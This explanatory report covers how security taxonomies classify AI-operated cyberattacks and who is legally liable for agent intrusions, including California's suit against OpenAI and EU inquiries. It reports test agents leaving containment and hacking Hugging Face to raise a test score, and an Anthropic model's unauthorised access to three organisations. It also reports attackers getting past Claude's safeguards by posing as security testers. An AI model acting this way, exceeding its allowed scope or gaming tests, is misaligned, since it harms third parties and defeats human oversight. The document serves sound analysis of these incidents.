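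The split also helps prevent misleading statistics. Sophos gives the example of a claim that "AI-related incidents are up 300%", which would be meaningless if it combined phishing emails written by GPT with coding agents that installed poisoned packages. Counting every intrusion that involves an agent would be a similar mistake, because some of those agents belong to the victim, such as a coding agent that lets malware into its own company's systems.

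### What the MITRE catalogue leaves out

The obvious place to record labels like these is MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which most analysts already use. Guru and colleagues matched all 13,873 of their observations to its entries, but still concluded that it omits what made the most dangerous users dangerous. For example, an agent might fail to guess a password on one machine and decide to attack another. The catalogue has entries for guessing passwords and for moving between machines, but none for the decision. When they wrote in June 2026, it also had no entry for an AI that links the steps of a whole attack together or selects its own targets.

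Each entry in the catalogue belongs under a particular aim, such as stealing passwords, but these decisions are made throughout the attack. Guru and colleagues therefore want MITRE to add categories that cut across the existing ones, and Anthropic is discussing the idea with MITRE. One could object that human attackers also decide what to do next, and nobody thought the catalogue needed an entry for that. Anthropic answers that an agent's decisions determine how fast an operation moves and how many victims it can reach, and that GTG-1002's choice of techniques was otherwise ordinary.

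Sysdig's *Defaulting on tech debt* (Graslie, 2026) found a similar pattern but drew a different lesson. It mapped eight AI-enabled operations, including GTG-1002 and JADEPUFFER, and found no new ATT&CK techniques. Seven of the eight used T1059, which covers running commands and scripts and which Graslie calls the most ordinary technique in the catalogue. Graslie concludes that the operator had changed but the attack had not.

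The perfect match can't show that the list is complete, because an analyst who matches actions to a fixed list will mostly find actions that are on it. The eight cases also predate exploit_agent, which attacked websites in a familiar way but found the flaws itself, which used to require a specialist.

Graslie used ATT&CK to describe what happened on the victims' systems and added a second catalogue, MITRE ATLAS, to describe how the attackers used their models, which ATT&CK leaves out. Sophos points out that ATLAS was designed mainly for attacks on AI systems and only marginally covers attacks that use AI. MITRE's recent work has the same focus. MITRE (2026) reports on a project to help defenders rehearse threats to AI systems, starting with hostile instructions hidden in what an organisation's chatbot reads.

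The pairing works when an attacker first has to get past a model's safeguards. The operators of GTG-1002 told Claude they were security testers, which was in a sense an attack on Claude itself, and ATLAS is well suited to recording that. BOSSAI's operator did most of his hacking with models that had no safety training left to defeat, so an analyst would have much less to enter in ATLAS, even though his agents were just as active.

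MITRE has meanwhile been adding AI to ATT&CK. Its April release included four new campaigns, one of them "a notable AI-orchestrated campaign", according to the security company SCYTHE. The October release, described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), added the intrusions into Mexican government systems as an "AI-assisted breach", along with techniques that MITRE calls AI-focused and AI-enabled. MITRE does not say in its summary that any of these techniques covers the orchestration of a whole attack. Anthropic had mapped its accounts to an older version of ATT&CK and published its complaint four months before the October release, so part of the gap may have closed. MITRE is recording AI as something attackers do, in its lists of techniques and campaigns, and has not created a separate kind of group for AI-operated attackers.

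### Leaving the classes as they are

None of the large companies that name attackers seems to have published a full argument against a new class, so the case for keeping the existing classes has to come from shorter remarks and from what the companies do.

CrowdStrike called AI "a tool, target, and force multiplier" in August. Adam Meyers, who runs its adversary work, said that AI was changing how attackers plan, carry out and scale their operations, but the names the company gives its more than 290 adversaries still show a country, crime or hacktivism. The Russian security company Positive Technologies notes in *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) that MITRE catalogues behaviour rather than particular tools. It argues that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper, "but the underlying actions remain the same".

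Another argument against a separate class is that AI use will soon be too common to distinguish one attacker from another. A headline in ITPro quotes Google's researchers as saying "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If that is true, a class for attackers who use AI would include all of them. Sysdig's class is narrower because it excludes attackers who only use a chatbot to write emails, but it could also come to include most attackers. CyberInsider reports that Google found both criminals and state-backed hackers building systems of agents. One financially motivated attacker used several agents to build and launch a large password-theft campaign in under six hours.

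Google could add a word for AI-operated attackers without changing its naming system. The second word of each name can show an attacker's motivation, attribution or "activity type", and Google Threat Intelligence Group chooses whichever matters most for defence and response. The sample of categories Google published in July has no word for AI-operated attackers, and Microsoft's list of categories has nothing for AI either. As of early December 2026, none of Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike or MITRE appears to have added a class for AI-operated attackers.

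### What a class has to do

One test of these proposals, suggested by Google's rule, is whether a defender or a government would do anything differently on learning an attacker's class. A good class should also help predict what the attacker will do next, and analysts should be able to tell who belongs in it from evidence they can realistically get. It should also be stable, so that an attacker doesn't move in and out of it whenever it changes software.

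The list of classes needs to be stable, as does the membership of each class, because changing categories creates work for the people who use them. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) explains that the April release split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into two. Defense Evasion had been the most common tactic in Anthropic's data, present on 84% of the accounts. Anyone who repeats the study with the new version will have to convert the old figure before comparing it. The security site Hermes Codex told defenders to update their detection systems at once, because a technique that many of them tracked now had a different number.

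The old classes do well on most of these points. An extortionist and a spy usually do different things once inside a network, and victims and governments respond to them differently. A group that China sponsors stays in the same class when it changes its tools. But analysts often don't have enough evidence to establish an attacker's sponsor, and in some cases they can't establish a motive either.

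### The five cases

The next table sets out what investigators have reported about five cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Sponsor | Motive | Degree of autonomy | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | China, according to Anthropic | Espionage | AI-operated; people chose the targets and approved key steps | Operators ordered the break-ins |
| JADEPUFFER | None known | Extortion | AI-operated from break-in to ransom note, as far as Sysdig could see | Operator chose the victim |
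| exploit_agent | Unknown | Unknown | AI-operated; no person involved in finding and exploiting flaws | Operators built it to attack, but it may have picked individual victims |
| GREYVIBE | Unknown; its work suits Russian interests | Probably espionage, perhaps also money | AI-assisted | Operators pursued chosen victims for months |
| Hugging Face | None | A better test score | AI-operated; nobody directed the attack | Staff did not intend it, but the agents chose to break in |

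Here is how each proposal would classify them, using Sophos' levels for the label.

| Case | New class | Old class with a label | Old class only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | ATA | Nation-state, AI-orchestrated | Nation-state |
| JADEPUFFER | ATA | Criminal, AI-orchestrated | Criminal |
| exploit_agent | ATA | Unknown, AI-orchestrated | Unknown |
| GREYVIBE | Not an ATA | Unknown, mostly AI-generated | Unknown |
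| Hugging Face | ATA, if one takes the definition literally | No class, AI-orchestrated | No class |

### Spies and thieves together

The new class, ATA, includes both the spies of GTG-1002 and the extortionist JADEPUFFER. A hospital that learned only that an ATA was in its network would not know whether to expect a ransom demand, and a foreign ministry would not know whether it was dealing with a crime or a diplomatic incident.

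The class is also of limited help to defenders deciding how to respond. For ATAs, Danielson recommends requiring a second login step, limiting access, installing security updates, protecting administrators' accounts and watching for unusual behaviour, all of which organisations should do anyway. Morin recommends that cloud security teams aim to detect an attack in five seconds, assess it in five minutes and respond in another five. Sysdig set those targets in 2023, and Morin says they still hold for attacks that AI carries out.

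Membership in the class wouldn't be very stable either. GREYVIBE could become an ATA by downloading ARTEX, with the same people still targeting the same Ukrainian soldiers. VAPOR PANDA presumably made a similar change, and CrowdStrike kept it under a name that shows its connection to China.

Sysdig's supporters have a good reply in the case of exploit_agent. Google did not name a group or a state, as Otto noted, and nobody outside knows what the operators wanted. Under the old classes, analysts can only record the attacker as unknown. With the label "ATA", defenders at least know to expect fast, noisy attacks on software that has just received a security fix, and to look for scripts that include explanations of what they do. Analysts also know not to infer state involvement from the attacker's skill. The term is therefore useful early in an investigation, when a victim may have good evidence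 of an agent but none about who sent it. But a label next to the word "unknown" would convey the same information, and analysts could keep it if they later identified a sponsor.

### Measuring autonomy from outside

A label has its own problem, which it shares with the new class. The victim often can't tell how autonomous the agent was.

Morin's test is whether the attack pauses. "An ATA doesn't pause," she writes, while a person directing each step leaves gaps. GTG-1002 would fail this test because its operators stopped to review the agent's findings, although Claude did most of the hacking. Agents also pause for reasons unrelated to people, such as a slow scan or a provider's limit on requests. The length of an attack can be uncertain too. Morin says that the first ATA Sysdig detected took under an hour to reach and copy its victim's database, and Graslie says under ten hours. They may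 have counted from different points, but a person would have had plenty of time to intervene over ten hours.

Analysts can also label the same intrusion differently. MITRE calls the Mexican government breach AI-assisted. Sophos uses the scripts from that breach as an example of the lowest level of AI involvement but places other parts of the breach in the highest.

An AI provider can see much more, but it has to choose what to measure. The simplest measure is whether an attacker used an agent at all, but in Anthropic's study this was not very informative. About 80% of the banned users had misused Claude Code, its coding agent. Their risk scores were not statistically different from those of people who used only the chat window or connected their own software, even though the scoring system gave extra points for agentic tools. Guru and colleagues think the scaffold matters more, because it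 determines how much the agent can do without help. Operators who build their own scaffolds usually keep them on their own machines.

Supporters of a separate label can reply that sponsors are just as hard to identify, and analysts name them anyway. Anthropic published far better grounds for the agent's role in GTG-1002 than for China's. A label can also be useful without being precise. Sophos argues that the implications for defenders are similar whether an agent ran the whole attack or took over after a person broke in.

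The Diamond Model, which records the phase of each event and the analyst's confidence in each feature, could accommodate this uncertainty. An analyst would only have to add one more pair:

⟨autonomy, confidence⟩

A person and an agent did different parts of the ransomware attack that Bitdefender investigated in European schools, so the analyst would enter a different value for each phase. For JADEPUFFER, the analyst would enter "AI-orchestrated" with high confidence for the 31-second login fix and lower confidence elsewhere. Recording each phase separately would also prevent one fast sequence from determining the label for a whole intrusion.

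People who see AI as just a tool could still ask who would use a separate entry for AI-operated attackers. A government choosing sanctions would probably ignore it. Investigators would have more use for it, because a victim who knows early that an AI agent is carrying out the intrusion can plant canaries and ask AI providers to preserve their logs.

### An intrusion that nobody ordered

The Hugging Face case is a problem for all three proposals. The old classes depend on who backs the operator and what the operator wants, but here the operator was OpenAI, which had no backer and did not want the break-in. Microsoft has a family name for private companies that carry out or sell hacking. OpenAI is a private company and its agents hacked someone, but grouping it with firms that sell spyware would be misleading.

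Sysdig's definition covers OpenAI, which was an operator whose agents delivered the attack capability. Graslie lists the incident among the "agentic threats" that worry security leaders, next to GTG-1002 and JADEPUFFER. But "threat actor" normally means someone hostile, and Sysdig's definition has no condition about intent. A company whose test went wrong therefore falls into the same class as an extortionist who used the same kind of agent.

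Sophos' taxonomy doesn't have a place for the incident either, because both of its halves begin with "malicious". Nobody used AI maliciously, unless the agents count, and nobody attacked an AI system, unless Hugging Face counts as one because it hosts models. The nearest entry is for a coding agent that installs a poisoned package while doing its job. Sophos stresses that such an agent isn't malicious. In that case, though, an outsider wrote the malware and the agent's owner is the victim, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked somebody else. Sophos says the taxonomy is unfinished and expects to add to it.

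Supporters of the old classes can answer that a list of attackers doesn't need an entry for accidents. McKerchar, also of Sophos, saw the incident mainly as a failure of containment, which companies already have ways of recording. That is a sensible way to classify the case now that everyone knows what happened, but it would not have helped Hugging Face or the maintainers of RubyGems while they had no idea who was responsible. Analysts have to classify an intrusion while they are still investigating it, and if every class on their list assumes that somebody wanted the break-in, they will look for a motive.

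One remedy would be to record the operator's intent separately from the degree of autonomy, and to allow "unintended" and "unknown" as answers. GTG-1002 and the Hugging Face intrusion would then have the same entry for autonomy but different entries for intent. Victims will rarely be able to determine intent themselves. A hostile operator could call an attack an accident, so recording it as "unintended" should require the agent's instructions and logs, not just the operator's word.

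Even an entry left at "unknown" would remind analysts that the operator might not know about the attack, a possibility Hugging Face did not mention in its first account. If its analysts had been required to consider this, they might have asked the large AI companies to search their test logs, days before OpenAI made the connection by chance.

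## Who is legally responsible for an agent's intrusion

About a week after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI identified itself as their operator, but whether it broke the law is still in dispute. Once the operator is known, a court or government still has to apply a legal test, which depends on whether the accused is a state, a criminal defendant or a company being sued. No country treats an AI agent as a person who can be punished or made to pay, so legal responsibility for its actions has to fall on someone else.

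### States and private hackers

The usual starting point is the set of articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. Courts and governments treat most of the main rules as binding custom, although the articles are not a treaty. Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the acts of its organs, such as its army and intelligence services. Under Article 7, it is responsible even when officials exceed their orders, as long as they are acting in an official capacity.

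Under Article 8, private people's conduct counts as a state's if they were "acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" that state. International courts have disagreed about how much control this takes.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) set the stricter test, "effective control", in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had paid, trained and armed the contra rebels and helped select targets. The court held that this did not make the United States legally responsible for the rebels' abuses, because nobody had shown that it controlled the specific operations in which the abuses occurred. It did find that the United States had broken the law by supporting the rebels.

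In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test, "overall control", in the case of Duško Tadić. A state would be responsible for an organised armed group if it equipped or financed the group and also helped plan its activities, even without directing each operation. For individuals and unorganised groups, the tribunal still required specific instructions. The ICJ rejected the looser test in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, so effective control is the safer guide to current law. Some scholars prefer overall control for hacking because proof of specific orders is rare.

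Article 8 refers to "a person or group of persons", so the natural way to apply it to an AI-operated intrusion is to treat the agent as the tool of the person who started it and ask whether the state controlled that person.

| Who runs the agent | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence officer | State responsible under Article 4 | State responsible under Article 4 |
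| A contractor told to break into a named ministry | State responsible, because it gave instructions | State responsible, because it gave instructions |
| A contractor paid to collect anything useful | Probably not, unless the state directed the intrusion | Possibly, if the state helped to plan the contractor's work |
| A sympathiser given a tool | No | No, without specific instructions |

The officer's case is the easiest. If the officer's agent breaks into a hospital that was not on the target list, the state can hardly escape responsibility by saying that the software exceeded its orders, since the state would be responsible if the officer had broken in personally. But the victim state must also show that the intrusion broke an international obligation. Governments disagree about when hacking breaks one, and no general rule of international law forbids spying.

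An agent can widen the gap between the two tests when a state uses a contractor. Suppose an official asks a company for material on a neighbouring state's energy policy, and the company's agent picks 40 targets overnight. The official and the company's staff may not have known about any particular target in advance, so it would be hard to show that the state controlled that intrusion. The Commission's commentary on Article 8 suggests asking whether unauthorised conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Breaking into a ministry's software supplier to reach the ministry would probably be incidental, but mining cryptocurrency would go beyond the mission.

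A state that only gives a sympathiser an attack tool has done less than the United States did for the contras. An agent could complicate this, because its maker can build instructions into it. If an intelligence service distributes an agent configured to attack one country's ministries, and the sympathiser only starts it, there is a good argument that the sympathiser is acting on the state's instructions. The argument is stronger if the service runs the agent on its own servers and can stop it.

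A state can also be responsible for a private intrusion that it later adopts as its own, and it must not knowingly let people use its territory to harm other states. These rules also matter for accidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents gained access to an Australian government healthcare database. OpenAI is an American company, but nothing suggests that American officials ordered or directed the alleged intrusion, so Article 8 would not make it an act of the United States.

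### Proof in public accusations

International law sets no fixed standard of proof for publicly accusing a state of hacking. Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that a state acts as its own judge of the facts and does not need absolute certainty, but must act reasonably. Two years later the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said states have no legal duty to publish their evidence. A UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed in 2015 that accusations should be substantiated. The group added that evidence that an attack came from a country's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state.

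In practice, when governments state how confident they are in an attribution, they rely on their intelligence agencies' levels of confidence. The ICJ is more demanding, and in the Bosnian case it required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges as grave as genocide. A state that retaliates on the basis of an attribution also takes a legal risk, because international law permits countermeasures (responses that would otherwise be unlawful) only against the state that was actually responsible. Eichensehr has proposed requiring governments to publish enough evidence for others to check their accusations.

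AI providers' records will seldom settle the matter, because Article 8 requires evidence of what an official told the operator.

### Criminal intent

Prosecutors usually have to prove that a hacker meant to get into a system without permission. The Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to outlaw access that is intentional and "without right". The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation.

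An operator who orders an attack does not avoid liability by letting an agent choose the victims. Britain's Computer Misuse Act expressly does not require the intent to be directed at any particular computer. BOSSAI's operator could therefore have the necessary intent towards the Thai universities even though his agents selected them, and his instructions would be good evidence of it. Some operators, including GTG-1002's, pretend to be security testers when they instruct a model. A defendant might repeat that claim in court, but a genuine tester should be able to produce the client's permission.

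Legal responsibility is harder to assign when an agent goes further than its operator wanted. An early American case involved much simpler software. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread between computers by exploiting security flaws. He had tried to limit how often it copied itself but misjudged the rate, and it crashed machines across the country. Morris argued that he had not intended any damage. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the law at the time required prosecutors to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access. By the same reasoning, an operator who sends an agent to steal a company's files would still be guilty of the break-in if the agent unexpectedly deleted them. The operator might also be guilty of causing the damage, depending on whether the offence requires intent to cause damage or only recklessness.

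Unlike Morris, who meant his program to enter other people's computers, OpenAI's staff intended an attack on practice targets that they were entitled to attack. As KQED points out, OpenAI had told its models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company. On the published facts, it would be hard to prove that anyone intended access to Hugging Face.

Warnings that staff overlooked would not easily prove that anyone intended the break-in. Someone who ignores a known danger may be reckless, and someone who should have noticed it may be negligent, but neither amounts to intent. An employee who realised that an agent was inside a stranger's network and deliberately let it continue could be in a different position. Prosecuting the company would raise the same problem, because under American federal law a company is normally guilty through a crime that an employee or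 other representative commits in the course of their work. Courts would have to extend that rule a long way to count an agent's reasoning as the company's intent.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Civil law does not always require intent. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that agents had got out. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

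The state makes two legal claims:

- **Public nuisance.** California law lets public officials act against conditions that harm a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.
- **Unfair competition.** California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says OpenAI misled users and the public by promising that it tested its models under strict control.

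The nuisance claim concerns OpenAI's decision to run the tests as it did, and the deception claim concerns what it said about them, so neither requires the court to treat the agents' intent as OpenAI's. OpenAI would also gain little by blaming the agents' autonomy, because since January 2026 a California statute has barred anyone who developed or used an AI system from defending a claim for harm by saying that the system acted autonomously. Such defendants may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, which may be why the complaint relies so heavily on the earlier warnings.

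The nuisance claim looks less certain than the deception claim. Californian courts have used nuisance law against companies before, most prominently over lead paint, but in that case the danger was already in people's homes. Bonta has to persuade the court that future tests threaten the public at large, even though most known victims are organisations whose systems the agents entered.

Bonta wants a court order changing how OpenAI operates. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that he also wants the company to give up profits from the risky practices. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, adds that he is asking for repayment of money people and organisations lost, and for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Each defendant's penalty would depend on what the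 court counted as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control, the penalty would be $200,000. If it counted each person misled, as Californian courts have sometimes done, the penalty for misleading a million people would be $2.5 billion.

In a statement to reporters, OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. It also said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general's office. The state disputes the cooperation, alleging that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The argument that every lab has the same problem could also hurt OpenAI's case, because a widely known danger is easier to foresee.

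Four nonprofit groups, including Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, have prepared a complaint against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Unlike Bonta, the groups must show that they themselves lost money or property, because the law requires this of private plaintiffs.

Other states may bring their own cases. In a letter quoted by City & State PA (2026), a coalition of attorneys general told OpenAI that it "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection and data privacy statutes. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as one that OpenAI had "released", but the agents were running in an internal test. The difference could matter in court because much of the law on defective products applies only to products that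 a company has supplied to someone.

### The European inquiries

A dispute in Europe centres on the same distinction. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models since August 2026, and in October it sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), they concern the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

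On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies to its requests for information. It had not yet opened formal investigations but could do so that month. Such investigations could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at all. Some argue that it exempts research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market. This exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing deliberately carried out outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep their tests inside a laboratory or simulation.

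The Commission could reasonably argue that Article 55 covers work done before a model's release, because it requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the models' "development", as well as from their sale or use. That word would add little if everything a company did before release were exempt. The companies could reply that Article 55 applies only to models already on the market, so the duty covers only the development of those models. The exemption may therefore apply to some models and not others. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol together with a more capable model that it had not released, and the exemption fits the unreleased model better.

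Even a fine would not compensate the victims. The Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses renewed calls for such a law and the question of who should pay for harm during testing. The EU's new rules on defective products, which apply from 9 December 2026, cover software, but a company in Hugging Face's position could not rely on them. They compensate only individuals, and they apply only to products that have been placed on the market or put into service.

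### The SAFE AI Act's liability clause

In the United States, a draft bill would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed in early December.

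The clause's reach would depend largely on whose intention counted. If an action is unintended whenever the developer did not want it, Anthropic could be liable for GTG-1002's break-ins, which the operators ordered in violation of Anthropic's rules. If an action is unintended only when nobody ordered it, the clause would cover the attack on Hugging Face but exclude most criminal intrusions. The second reading better fits the incidents that prompted the bill.

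The draft is far from becoming law. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported in October that Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Earlier attempts suggest that liability rules may be difficult to pass. California's 2025 AI safety law passed only after losing its liability provisions, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

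### Should developers pay?

The case for making developers liable is strongest when they run the agents themselves. OpenAI chose the tests, decided which safeguards to switch off and held the records. Hugging Face had no say in any of this, and without OpenAI's records it would have struggled to prove carelessness in an ordinary negligence suit.

Supporters of strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was careful, can also argue that the rule gives developers a reason to consider whether each dangerous test is worth running, even after they have taken reasonable precautions. Suppose that better monitoring costs $2 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a $50 million intrusion from 10% to 2%. It prevents $4 million of expected harm a year, so a developer that refused to pay for it would probably be negligent. If the developer did pay for it, victims would bear the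 remaining $1 million a year of expected harm under negligence law. Under strict liability, the developer would bear that too.

The case against the developer is weaker when a customer misuses a model. The operator intended the harm, and other people may have written the scaffold or removed the model's safety training, as with the models that BOSSAI's operator hosted himself. The original developer could not see or stop what he did with them. If developers had to pay for whatever strangers did with a downloaded model, they might stop publishing models, including those that defenders use. Hugging Face, for example, relied on AI agents to analyse the July attack.

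Liability could also discourage companies from looking for accidents. Anthropic's three incidents came to light only because it searched its own test records. A company that expected a lawsuit after each discovery might search less thoroughly or keep fewer logs. The SAFE AI Act would require developers to report incidents, but they can report only what they have found. The requirement would therefore work best alongside rules on what companies must record and review.

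Finally, the prospect of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent against catastrophic harm, because the company would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage. The nonprofits' complaint cites a warning in Anthropic's stock market filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The SAFE AI Act would also have government evaluators test models before companies deployed them, even internally, which does not depend on anyone's ability to pay afterwards.
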